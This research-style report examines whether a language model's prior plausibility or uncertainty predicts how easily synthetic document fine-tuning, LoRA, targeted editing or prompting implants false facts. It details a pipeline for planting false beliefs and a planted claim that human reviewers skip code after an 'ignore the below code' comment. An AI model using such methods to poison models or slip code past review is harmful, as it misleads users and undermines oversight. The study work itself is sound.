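# Whether a language model's prior uncertainty predicts how easily fine-tuning overwrites its beliefs

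## What does it mean for a model to hold a belief weakly?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions, and the model learns facts from the text in the process. For example, a typical model gives 350°F (about 177°C) as the oven temperature for a cake. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of texts after this long initial phase. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, but it can also replace facts the model has learned. Researchers have fine-tuned models to recommend 450°F for cakes, and the models then use that temperature when they write recipes and oven software.

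Fine-tuning overwrites some facts more easily than others. A natural guess is that the facts a model believes weakly are the easiest to overwrite. If so, a model's prior belief (how true it takes a statement to be before fine-tuning) would predict how easily fine-tuning can change that belief. Testing this requires a way to measure how weakly a model holds an answer, and the half-dozen methods in use do not all measure the same thing.

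This report uses "belief" as a working term. Whether language models really have beliefs is an open question, but the experiments do not depend on the answer. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) borrows the word from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of raccoons, in which the reasoning that predicts the animal's behaviour is the same whether its inner state is called a belief or a data structure. The paper avoids "knowledge" because the traditional definition requires a known thing to be true and justified, which is difficult for a model to satisfy and impossible when the belief is a planted falsehood. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) treats believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". Models can be more or less consistent in this way, so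 they can hold a belief weakly.

### What fine-tuning changes

Each training step changes the model's weights, θ, to reduce the loss, L, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the next token in the training text. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η scales the size of the change. The model also uses these weights to produce other answers, so those answers can change too.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the new matrix is W′ = W + BA. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, where B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, the correction holds about one million. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts with rank-64 adapters and then tried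 rank 1, the smallest possible. At rank 1, one pass through 40,000 documents worked far less well, but ten passes restored strong results.

A prompt does not change a model's weights. If a developer writes at the top of a conversation that cakes bake at 450°F, the model will use the claim for as long as the text is there. Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and kept the best. The prompted models used the fact in practical tasks but often dropped it when told to reason from first principles.

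Targeted editing changes weights, but only a few that the method selects. AlphaEdit, a leading technique, treats a weight matrix as a lookup table. It finds the internal representation of a subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking") and changes what that subject retrieves, from 350°F to 450°F. This suits facts with a short subject and a short object. It did badly on longer stories in the same experiments. An edited model often adopted one aspect of the new fact and missed the rest, and giving the method more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

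### Writing a world where cakes bake at 450°F

Most of the experiments on implanted facts (claims that researchers, developers or attackers train into a model) use synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat the implanted fact as true. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described the pipeline, and Slocum's team later adjusted it.

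1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim holds. In the cake case, bakers preheat to 450°F and put frozen butter in the batter. From this they draw a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and then plans particular documents of each kind.
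3. The model writes the documents, several to a plan. The main experiments used 40,000 of them. In Slocum's runs each was about 500 tokens long, and a full set cost roughly $80 to generate.
4. The model criticises and revises every document for realism and for consistency with the universe context.
5. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict this text, as in its original training. Slocum's team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag in front of each synthetic document, which they left out of the loss. Without these two measures the model tends to bring up the implanted fact where it has no place.

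The revision step at first seemed to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues later found a bug that had withheld the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so revision was partly repairing inconsistent documents. Once the bug was fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum's tests also showed the importance of consistency. Consistency with the universe context and plain restatement of the claim helped much more than realism, and the fame of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference. With the number of documents held at 40,000, a wider range of document prompts hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it made the claim appear much more in answers to indirect ones.

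### Measuring the belief beforehand

The most direct measure of how strongly a model holds a belief is the probability it assigns to the answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. However, "350°F", "350 degrees" and "180°C" are more or less the same advice and have to share the probability between them, so a model may hold a belief firmly and still assign a low probability to one wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with the pair "computer" and "PC".

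The text before an answer affects its probability even more. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models and varied only the text before them. The average token probability was .149 after a bare question and .732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A prior belief measured by token probabilities therefore means little outside one fixed prompt. Likely text can also be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave France a higher probability than any other country. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found a correlation of −.63 between truth and log-probability across a set of such negated statements.

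Comparing two answers within the same prompt removes some of this. Log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), put even odds at 0. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, so the scale separates near-certain beliefs whose probabilities are close together. For two specific answers, the log-odds are log P(350°F) − log P(450°F). Slocum and colleagues used a similar measure for prior plausibility, which is how likely the model finds the new, usually false, fact before training on it. Before fine-tuning, they took the log-probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and it correlated with how well SDF later worked. Comparing two answers ignores the probability of all other answers, so odds of nine to one look the same whether the two answers hold all of the probability or one per cent of it.

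Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how widely a model spreads probability over all the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, one bit when two answers split it evenly, and higher when more answers share it evenly. This makes it the natural measure of prior uncertainty, but it does not show which answers have the probability. A model that puts 90% on 350°F and 10% on 375°F has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and so does a model that puts the 10% on 450°F. If the false claim is 450°F, only the second model already gives it any probability. Different wordings of one answer also inflate entropy unless they are first grouped by meaning.

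Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, or in different words, and count how often the answers agree. Hase and colleagues (2021) found that the small models they tested gave consistent answers across paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Even perfect agreement is only weak evidence of a firm belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then added misleading material to the prompt. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. Asking about neighbouring facts as well gave a better measure. Among answers with perfect agreement, accuracy under simulated peer pressure fell by 17.6 points where the model did well on neighbouring facts and by 28.8 points where it did poorly. These tests applied pressure through the prompt rather than fine-tuning, so they bear on overwriting (replacing a model's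 earlier answer by changing its weights) only by analogy.

Researchers can also ask the model how strongly it believes a claim. Slocum and colleagues had it rate each false fact from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true). This needs no access to the model's internals, but the rating may not estimate how likely the claim is to be true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the ratings of four non-reasoning models favoured the right one 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 62% to 80% for token probabilities and 50% for chance. On one benchmark, a model gave more than 98% of its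 answers a confidence of 100.

In Kim and Kang's data, stated confidence did better than token probability after a bare question but worse inside the original prompt. They also found that when the researchers supplied both a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, models rated the correct answer barely higher. Each result suggests that a self-rating is a poor stand-in for prior belief.

Truth probes bypass the output. A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers, whether it represents a statement as true. In the version that Marks and Tegmark proposed, one feeds the model true statements and false statements, records an activation vector for each, and averages the two groups. The difference of the means gives a direction,

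θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean for true statements and μ⁻ the mean for false ones, and θ now stands for this direction and no longer for the weights. A new statement with activation x gets the score

p(x) = σ(θᵀx), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Wang and colleagues built such a probe from 200 pairs of right and wrong Spanish translations, and it sorted statements about cities and the sizes of numbers with an average accuracy of 0.95. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the same kind of probe gave the false cake claim a prior of 0.27 in a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters and 0.09 in one with 8 billion.

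Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, warn against treating those figures as probabilities. The function σ maps any score to the range from 0 to 1 without calibrating it, and a score of 0.5 can mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot distinguish true from false. The reading also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of a Llama model, these probes classified similar sentences almost perfectly but got negated ones backwards, so they were probably responding to the form of the sentence. Slocum and colleagues found that system prompts alone, with no change to the weights, made standard probes classify most kinds of false claim as true. A probe reading therefore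 describes the model in one context and may not match what the model has stored.

### Four conditions that pass for uncertainty

A model may have no view on whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They count a model as having no view when its support for the statement falls below the threshold for true and its support for the negation falls below the threshold for false. A probe with only two labels must still label such a statement true or false, and often does so confidently. Training the model on such a claim overwrites nothing, because the model had no earlier answer.

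A model is torn when it has seen conflicting answers in training, perhaps 350°F in some recipes and 325°F in others, and assigns substantial probability to each. The term "prior uncertainty" fits this condition best. High entropy alone does not establish it, because a model that guesses blindly among invented countries also has high entropy.

A model can also be confident on thin evidence, which most of the measures would not detect. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a Qwen3 model was asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It named Marcelo Viana every time, so its entropy in the sample was zero, but it switched to Jacob Palis once simulated colleagues in the prompt preferred him. The belief may have lacked evidence weight, the amount of evidence behind a belief, which can differ between two beliefs of equal probability. Questions about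 neighbouring facts come closest to measuring it.

Finally, the terms of the question may be in dispute. A model could have learned every relevant fact about cheesecakes and still give divided answers on whether a cheesecake is a cake, because the people who wrote its training text disagree. This is a contested category, a classification on which informed people disagree or whose definition has changed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count both contested claims and claims about things absent from a model's training data among those it may represent as neither true nor false, so even a three-way probe can fail to distinguish the two.

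### What it takes for the new fact to hold

It is just as easy to be vague about whether fine-tuning has succeeded. At a minimum, the model should state the new fact when asked, but this is a weak test. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, it scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

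Keeping the fact when challenged is a stricter test of belief. The challenges included a warning to the model that it had just learned something false and a four-turn debate with a second model. SDF models mostly kept their implanted facts through both, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. One model, reasoning at length about baking cakes, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

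The fact may also change answers other than the one trained, whether or not the change follows logically. This is called spread. The researchers looked for logical spread by asking about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Spread and resistance to challenge don't always occur together. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but picked out the true one when they showed it descriptions of both. Slocum's team uses the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training when it is used, challenged or read from the activations.

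Wang and colleagues left open the separate question of whether the model keeps the fact after further training. They pointed to earlier work on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge, in which the true information often stayed in the weights and a little more fine-tuning could bring it back. A model might recommend 450°F, defend it in debate and account for it when budgeting for worn-out ovens, even though 350°F could still be recovered from its weights.

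## Is a false fact easier to implant if the model already finds it plausible?

A false fact is generally easier to implant if the model already finds it plausible. Researchers who implant false facts with synthetic documents have had more success with invented news than with invented physics, and the gap is especially clear when they make the model examine the claim. Experiments with targeted editing mostly show the same pattern. But prior plausibility explains only part of the variation in how easily false facts are implanted, perhaps 40% on some tests and much less on others. It also differs from prior uncertainty, because a model can be quite sure of the true answer and still find one false answer more believable than another.

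### From golf news to the law of gravity

In the most direct test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one fact at a time. They grouped the facts by how hard they expected each one would be to implant.

- Nine are egregious, meaning that they contradict basic science, history or common knowledge. Gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, or cakes bake at 450°F.
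- Five are subtle technical falsehoods that sound reasonable until someone checks them. One is that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five are false versions of events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. In one, the golfer Dustin Johnson turns down a move to LIV Golf in 2022.
- Five are false versions of events after the cutoff, which the training data could not cover. In one, the Assad regime in Syria does not fall.

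The researchers asked each fine-tuned model open questions about its fact, and another language model judged whether each answer fit the false version or the true one. They discarded ambiguous answers, so each score is the share of clear answers that fit the false version. For most facts, the answers fit the false version more often than the true one, and the exceptions were mainly egregious facts.

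The same pattern appeared when the researchers challenged the implanted facts. Scores fell only slightly when they put their warning about a false fact in the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). In the debates, the fine-tuned models often argued back with details from the universe context. In a third test, the researchers gave the model a passage that assumed the implanted fact and asked it what was false. It usually missed the falsehood unless the fact was one of the least plausible. For example, the model trained on cubic gravity could name that law as the error in the passage. Egregious facts also did worst in practical tasks such as writing code. A specially trained probe could distinguish the activations produced by the implanted facts from those of true statements, except for some of the news stories.

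The researchers tested whether longer reasoning would reduce a model's belief in the implanted facts. They used Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, with two egregious facts, two subtle ones and two from before the cutoff. They told it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse more rigorously, or to imagine that it had a full working day, and in some runs they forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens. None of these methods reliably reduced belief with up to about 1,200 reasoning tokens, beyond which the model began to repeat itself. However, the researchers averaged the results over all six facts, so a drop in belief confined to the two egregious facts could be hard to see.

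The high scores for events after the cutoff should be discounted somewhat. The real events chosen for the test were newsworthy and therefore surprising, and in the false versions the surprise never happened. Llama often preferred those versions before any fine-tuning. It also refused to answer about half of the open questions on these events, citing its cutoff. The fine-tuned models still refused about a fifth, and the scores leave out all refused questions.

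Wang and colleagues had reached a similar result six months earlier with twelve facts, four in each of three classes, with no subtle class. Their main model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model. They concluded that the method could insert all but the most implausible facts. In their strictest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false worlds and reasoned about which was more likely to be real. Scores were highest for events after the training cutoff, lower for events before it, and lowest for egregious facts. On easier tests, such as multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning moved the models towards the false version in every class.

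These classes are the researchers' guesses about what a model will find hard to believe, and some look odd. The egregious class in the earlier study includes the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is standing, but also the claim that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, which is no stranger than many true news stories.

Besides being less plausible, egregious false facts tend to contradict truths that have more evidence behind them and more connections to other facts. A model may have been trained on a few hundred articles about a golfer's contract, but it has seen the inverse-square law in textbooks, lecture notes and worked problems, along with many facts about orbits that depend on it. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that some false claims only have to displace obscure knowledge with little training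 data behind it. We therefore can't tell from comparing the classes whether cubic gravity fails because it is implausible, because the evidence for the inverse-square law is overwhelming, or because so many other facts would have to change with it.

### What the model's own probabilities predict

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues replaced the classes with two measurements of the model before fine-tuning. The first was the model's own rating of each false fact from 1 to 10. The second was the log-probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions that also offered the true one, averaged over all the questions about that fact. They then checked how well each measurement predicted the model's belief after fine-tuning, as measured by five tests that did not include debate.

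The table gives the correlations across the 24 facts. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variance in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other.

| Test after fine-tuning | r with log-probability of the false option | Share of variance | r with the model's own rating | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.634 | 40% | 0.178 | 3% |
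| Multiple choice | 0.388 | 15% | 0.137 | 2% |
| Comparing the two universe contexts | 0.572 | 33% | 0.575 | 33% |
| Warning about a false fact | 0.643 | 41% | 0.201 | 4% |
| Finding the falsehood in a text | 0.625 | 39% | 0.732 | 54% |

The plots and the table label these figures r, but the caption beneath the plots gives values of r² "near 0.6 for most metrics". The two labels can't both be right, since an r of 0.6 makes r² only 0.36. If the caption is right, the printed numbers are shares of variance. The log-probability would then account for 63% of the variance on open questions and 39% on multiple choice, and r would be 0.80 and 0.62. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it is safer to treat the printed numbers as r, which implies a weaker relationship.

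With only 24 facts, the correlations are also imprecise. The usual approximation converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.22 here. For open questions, r = 0.634 becomes z = 0.75, and going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.83. Prior plausibility could account for anything from a tenth to two-thirds of the variance. For multiple choice, the interval is −0.02 to 0.68, so those data are only just compatible with no relationship. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the approximation treats the facts as independent draws from one population, and these were hand-picked from four classes.

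The log-probability predicts multiple-choice scores worst, even though it comes from the same kind of question. This is probably because most facts score high on multiple choice after training on 40,000 documents, which leaves little variation to predict. Scores on the harder tests still differ from fact to fact.

The self-ratings barely predict the results of three of the tests. They predict as well as the log-probability when the model compares universe contexts, and slightly better when it looks for a falsehood in a text. Perhaps this is because rating a claim and criticising a text both require the model to assess the claim explicitly, whereas an ordinary question only requires an answer. But the gap between 0.732 and 0.625 is well within the noise for 24 facts, so it is weak evidence.

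A more basic problem is that the log-probability may be ambiguous. If the researchers scaled the probabilities of the two options to sum to one, then P(false) = 1 − P(true), so a low P(false) can mean either that the model finds the false fact absurd or that it knows the true one very well.

It doesn't measure prior uncertainty either. If a model gives the false option a probability of 0.02 for one fact and 0.98 for another, it is equally sure of both answers (the entropy is 0.14 bits for each), but it needs hardly any training to adopt the second false option. Some of the events after the cutoff may be like this, since Llama gave the false versions higher probability from the start. The appendix therefore supports the idea that a model more readily ends up believing what it already found likely, but it does not show that being unsure makes a model easier to change. All five tests also record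 final belief, whereas the change in belief can correlate with the prior in the opposite direction.

### Less plausible facts take more documents

Plausibility also affects how much training a false fact needs. Slocum and colleagues trained models on six of their facts, two from each class except events after the cutoff, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000, the models scored high on open questions and multiple choice for the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff. Scores for the egregious facts kept rising with more documents. Scores on the test that compares the two universe contexts also kept rising, which suggests that a model can give the new answer well before it favors that answer in a direct comparison with the old one.

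They also tested whether the number of different documents matters when the number of training steps is fixed, by training either once on 40,000 documents or repeatedly on a smaller set. A much smaller set worked about as well for the more plausible facts, but not for the egregious ones. For example, one egregious claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". Belief in this claim, measured with open-ended questions, dropped from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. Implausible claims therefore seem to need a wider variety of documents than plausible ones.

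More capable models do not appear harder to fool, as they should be if prior plausibility decided everything, since they know the truth better. For instance, the false cake claim had a lower prior on a truth probe in an 8-billion-parameter Llama than in a 3-billion-parameter one. But when Wang and colleagues implanted their egregious facts in three Claude models of increasing capability (Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5 and a later version of Sonnet 3.5), overall belief stayed roughly constant. They found the same in OpenAI's GPT models and in a set of models that differed only in size, where scores on the two tests that pit the true version against the false one stayed flat or rose with size. Slocum and colleagues also report that implanting works as well or better in larger models.

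Larger models may learn more from each document, which would offset their firmer priors. Whatever the reason, a low prior helps predict which facts will be hard to implant in a given model, but it is a poor guide for comparing models. These experiments also cover only models from 2024 and 2025, and today's strongest models are far more capable.

### Evidence from targeted editing

Before SDF became common, most research on changing a model's facts used targeted edits of a single sentence. This work is useful here because it tested thousands of facts instead of 24 and measured the new and old answers separately.

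Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, called a new fact perplexing if the model gave it a low probability beforehand. For a prompt such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of", where the edit changes "cat" to "dog", they defined

perplexingness = −log P(dog) before the edit,

ineffectiveness = −log P(dog) after the edit.

A positive correlation between the two means that implausible facts end up with lower probabilities. The experiments covered three older models, GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and four methods. Two were forms of fine-tuning, one that adjusts a single layer and one that uses LoRA. The other two, ROME and MEMIT, are targeted editing methods that, like AlphaEdit, treat the weights as a store of associations.

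On 2,000 false facts from CounterFact, a standard collection for testing edits, the correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and method. It ranged from 0.062 for ROME on GPT-J to 0.640 for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large, and from 0.158 to 0.482 for the two forms of fine-tuning. All twelve correlations were statistically significant, but with 2,000 facts even a weak correlation can be significant, and one of 0.062 accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance.

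The researchers built a second set of 198 facts about categories, using chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. For the two forms of fine-tuning, the relationship was much stronger on this set than on CounterFact, with correlations from 0.454 to 0.893. For ROME and MEMIT, it was weaker than on CounterFact in five of the six cases, and close to zero on GPT-J. So the strength of the effect depends on the method and the facts. Some correlation would appear even if every edit raised the log-probability of the new answer by the same amount, since facts that start lower would still finish lower.

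Ge and colleagues also looked at the probability of the original fact and found no significant correlation with the result of the edit. This doesn't support the natural guess that weakly held beliefs are the easiest to overwrite, though edits did work better when the model already found the new answer likely. The finding about the original fact deserves less weight than the others because they describe it as an early effort, give no coefficients, and measured only how probable the new answer became. An edit can make "dog" likely while "cat" remains likely too.

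In each chain of category facts, the researchers made one specific change (a British Shorthair is a kind of dog) and one abstract change (a cat is a kind of plant). The abstract changes had higher perplexity in all three models, and they were harder to make with MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and with ROME on GPT-2 XL. One explanation the researchers offer is that turning cats into plants implicitly turns every breed of cat into a plant too. But both forms of fine-tuning worked about equally well on specific and abstract changes, so this explanation cannot apply to every method.

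*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found a similar pattern with MEND, a method that uses small helper networks to make an edit. It arranged facts from subjects such as biology and economics in a hierarchy, from general root facts to specific leaf facts. Leaf facts were the easiest to change in almost every comparison. In the largest biology run, edits succeeded for 40.5% of leaf facts and 20.3% of root facts. The comparison did not measure how confident the model was in each fact, so general facts might be harder to change because the model is more confident in them or because more facts depend on them.

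High confidence in the old answer does not by itself block an edit. *CaseEdit* (2025) tracked how a model divided its probability among five answers to everyday common-sense questions. Before the edit, the model typically put most of it on the original answer. A single AlphaEdit edit moved much of that probability to the new answer, often leaving some on the original and spreading the rest over the three wrong options. The new answer gradually lost probability as the researchers added up to 200 unrelated edits, so it may be less secure than the original was. The experiment did not compare these facts with ones the model had been unsure about, and therefore does not show whether those would have been easier to change.

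### When the false fact is in the prompt

A false claim in a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model still has all its earlier knowledge when it answers, and if prior plausibility matters at all, it should matter here. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models, like fine-tuned ones, acted on most false facts in practical tasks but did worse with egregious ones. Even with 20 example exchanges added to the prompt, eight of which treated the false fact as true, prompting still did worse than SDF, and the difference was largest for egregious facts.

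In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe whatever a prompt told it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, mostly false. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They then used the tag to state false facts that the model had never trained on. They also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

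They used a Jacobian lens to test whether the model still represented a fact as false. This tool translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms like "wrong" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after reading a false fact in the tag and 0.007 after a true one. After fine-tuning, the average for false facts fell to 0.013.

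They compared this reading with behaviour for 80 facts, using four conversations per fact. In each, the user asked about the fact and then twice insisted that it was wrong. The original model kept to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, the fine-tuned model in 47% and the model with reinforcement learning in 55%. The model with reinforcement learning tended to keep to a fact less often if the fact produced more falsity words while the model answered (rank correlation −0.37, 95% interval −0.53 to −0.16). The fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning showed no such link (+0.03, interval −0.20 to +0.26).

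This looks like the pattern for implanted facts, but it is weaker evidence about prior belief than it appears. Sutradhar and Roger took the reading from the trained model with the false fact already in its prompt, so it measures the doubt that remained after training. A fact could score low either because the model had always found it plausible or because training had removed its doubts. It is also unclear why the link appears only after reinforcement learning, and even then the reading accounts for about 14% of the variation in how the facts rank.

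Another of their comparisons comes closer to testing the effect of prior belief. They took false claims from two public datasets and kept only those that the original Qwen model rejected without the tag. Most were implausible claims about well-known people and places, such as that Kuching is a province of Taiwan. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model acted on about 55% of these without citing the prompt, compared with about 78% of the researchers' own held-out facts. This is consistent with implausible facts being harder to implant, but the two groups also came from different sources, and the researchers' own facts resembled the training data more closely. Reinforcement learning closed most of the gap.

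Facts about events after the knowledge cutoff did not follow this pattern. On every test, models that received these facts in the tag fell further behind models fine-tuned on the individual fact, even though having no earlier belief to overcome should make such facts the easiest to accept. Sutradhar and Roger explain that a model with no knowledge of an event tends to attribute the claim to the prompt, which their scoring counts as a failure. The model may well have accepted the claim, but it did not treat it as prior knowledge.

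Prompting can undo some of the effect of fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues restated a false fact in the system prompt of models they had already trained on it. This slightly raised belief in subtle facts and events before the cutoff, but significantly lowered belief in egregious facts. Perhaps stating the claim explicitly leads the model to examine it, much as the critique test does, and to reject a claim as implausible as cubic gravity.

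## Why do confident beliefs sometimes move more than uncertain ones?

After fine-tuning, models usually believe plausible false facts more firmly than implausible ones, but their belief in the plausible facts has not necessarily changed more. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that fine-tuning raised the lowest truth-probe scores the most and lowered the highest scores the most. The researcher concluded that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable. Part of this pattern occurs because training makes larger updates on answers the model considers unlikely. Part may also come from how the study measured change.

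### Three false facts and 360 statements

The study trained the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models on three of the egregious facts from Wang and colleagues: the cake-baking claim (40,000 synthetic documents), the dwarf planet MakeMake II (60,000) and location-dependent mathematics (80,000). Each training run covered one fact in a single pass through its documents.

For each fact, the researcher used a language model to write 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, 20 negations of those statements and 20 unrelated controls. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. One control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. With two models and three facts, this gave 360 pairs of probe scores from before and after training. The table shows the averages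 and the scores for the false facts themselves.

| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Implied statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
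| Variable mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

All six scores for the false facts rose. The cake claim's score in the 8B model rose by 0.38, more than three of the other five did, but it still finished lowest, at 0.47. The dwarf planet claim had little room to rise in the 3B model, where the probe already scored it at 0.94.

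The results for related statements are less consistent. In the 3B model, scores for the implied statements rose for all three facts, and scores for the negations fell for two. But the 3B model's scores on the controls also changed, and they should not have. The 8B model's control scores mostly stayed the same, and only the mathematics claim clearly spread to related statements. For the other two facts, scores for the implied statements and their negations both fell slightly, even as the score for the fact itself rose. The scores can't be coherent probabilities, because a statement and its negation can't both become less likely. In the 3B model, the average scores for the dwarf planet's implied statements and their negations added up to 1.20 even before training, so shifts of a few hundredths mean little.

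The study's main finding is that a statement's prior was correlated with its shift. Implied statements that started low rose more than those that started high, with an average rank correlation of −0.67. Negations that started high fell more than those that started low, with an average of −0.39. The controls showed no systematic trend. The researcher had removed any statement that merely repeated the trained fact, so these correlations describe how training spread to related statements. Only the six scores for the facts themselves are direct evidence about overwriting.

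### The arithmetic of an update

A toy model shows why an unlikely answer can move a long way. Suppose a model chooses between an old answer and a new one, and every training example gives the new one. Let p be the probability of the new answer and s = log(p/(1−p)) its log-odds, and suppose that training adjusts s directly. The standard loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to s is −(1−p). Gradient descent therefore raises the log-odds at the rate

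ds/dt = 1 − p,

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the new answer has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. At 90%, the push is only 0.10, because the model already expects the answer and has little left to learn from it.

The same factor appears in real language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* for the score that a model gives each possible next token. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the gradient across all of a model's parameters was roughly proportional to 1−p, although this was during reinforcement learning.

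On the probability scale, the order changes. Each small rise in s raises p by p(1−p) times as much, so

dp/dt = p(1−p)².

The change in probability is largest at p = 1/3 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. So a very unlikely answer can be among the fastest to move in log-odds but among the slowest to move in probability.

Solving the first equation shows that the training time needed to reach even odds is 1 − s₀ − exp(s₀), where s₀ is the starting log-odds. The table tracks four starting points.

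| Starting probability | Rise in log-odds by time 5 | Probability at time 5 | Probability at time 20 | Time to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.97 | already past |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 5.6 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 | 0.00015 | 0.82 | 14.8 |

At time 5, the one-in-a-million answer has moved furthest in log-odds, but the model would still give the old answer. By time 20, all four answers have high probabilities. What a prior predicts therefore depends on how long training lasts. After a short run, it largely determines which of the new answers the model gives. After a long run, the final probabilities are similar, and the answers differ mostly in how far their log-odds moved. This fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that implausible facts need more documents. It also suggests that a low prior is a modest obstacle for anyone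 who can train longer, since a one-in-a-million answer takes less than three times as long to learn as a one-in-a-hundred answer.

The toy model can also separate prior uncertainty from prior plausibility. Suppose a model gives 450°F a probability of 1%. It might put the other 99% on 350°F, or spread it evenly over 99 other temperatures. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training raises the score of the new answer and lowers each rival's score in proportion to that rival's probability. The log-odds of the new answer against all its rivals then rise at the rate

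(1 − p)(1 + Σqⱼ²),

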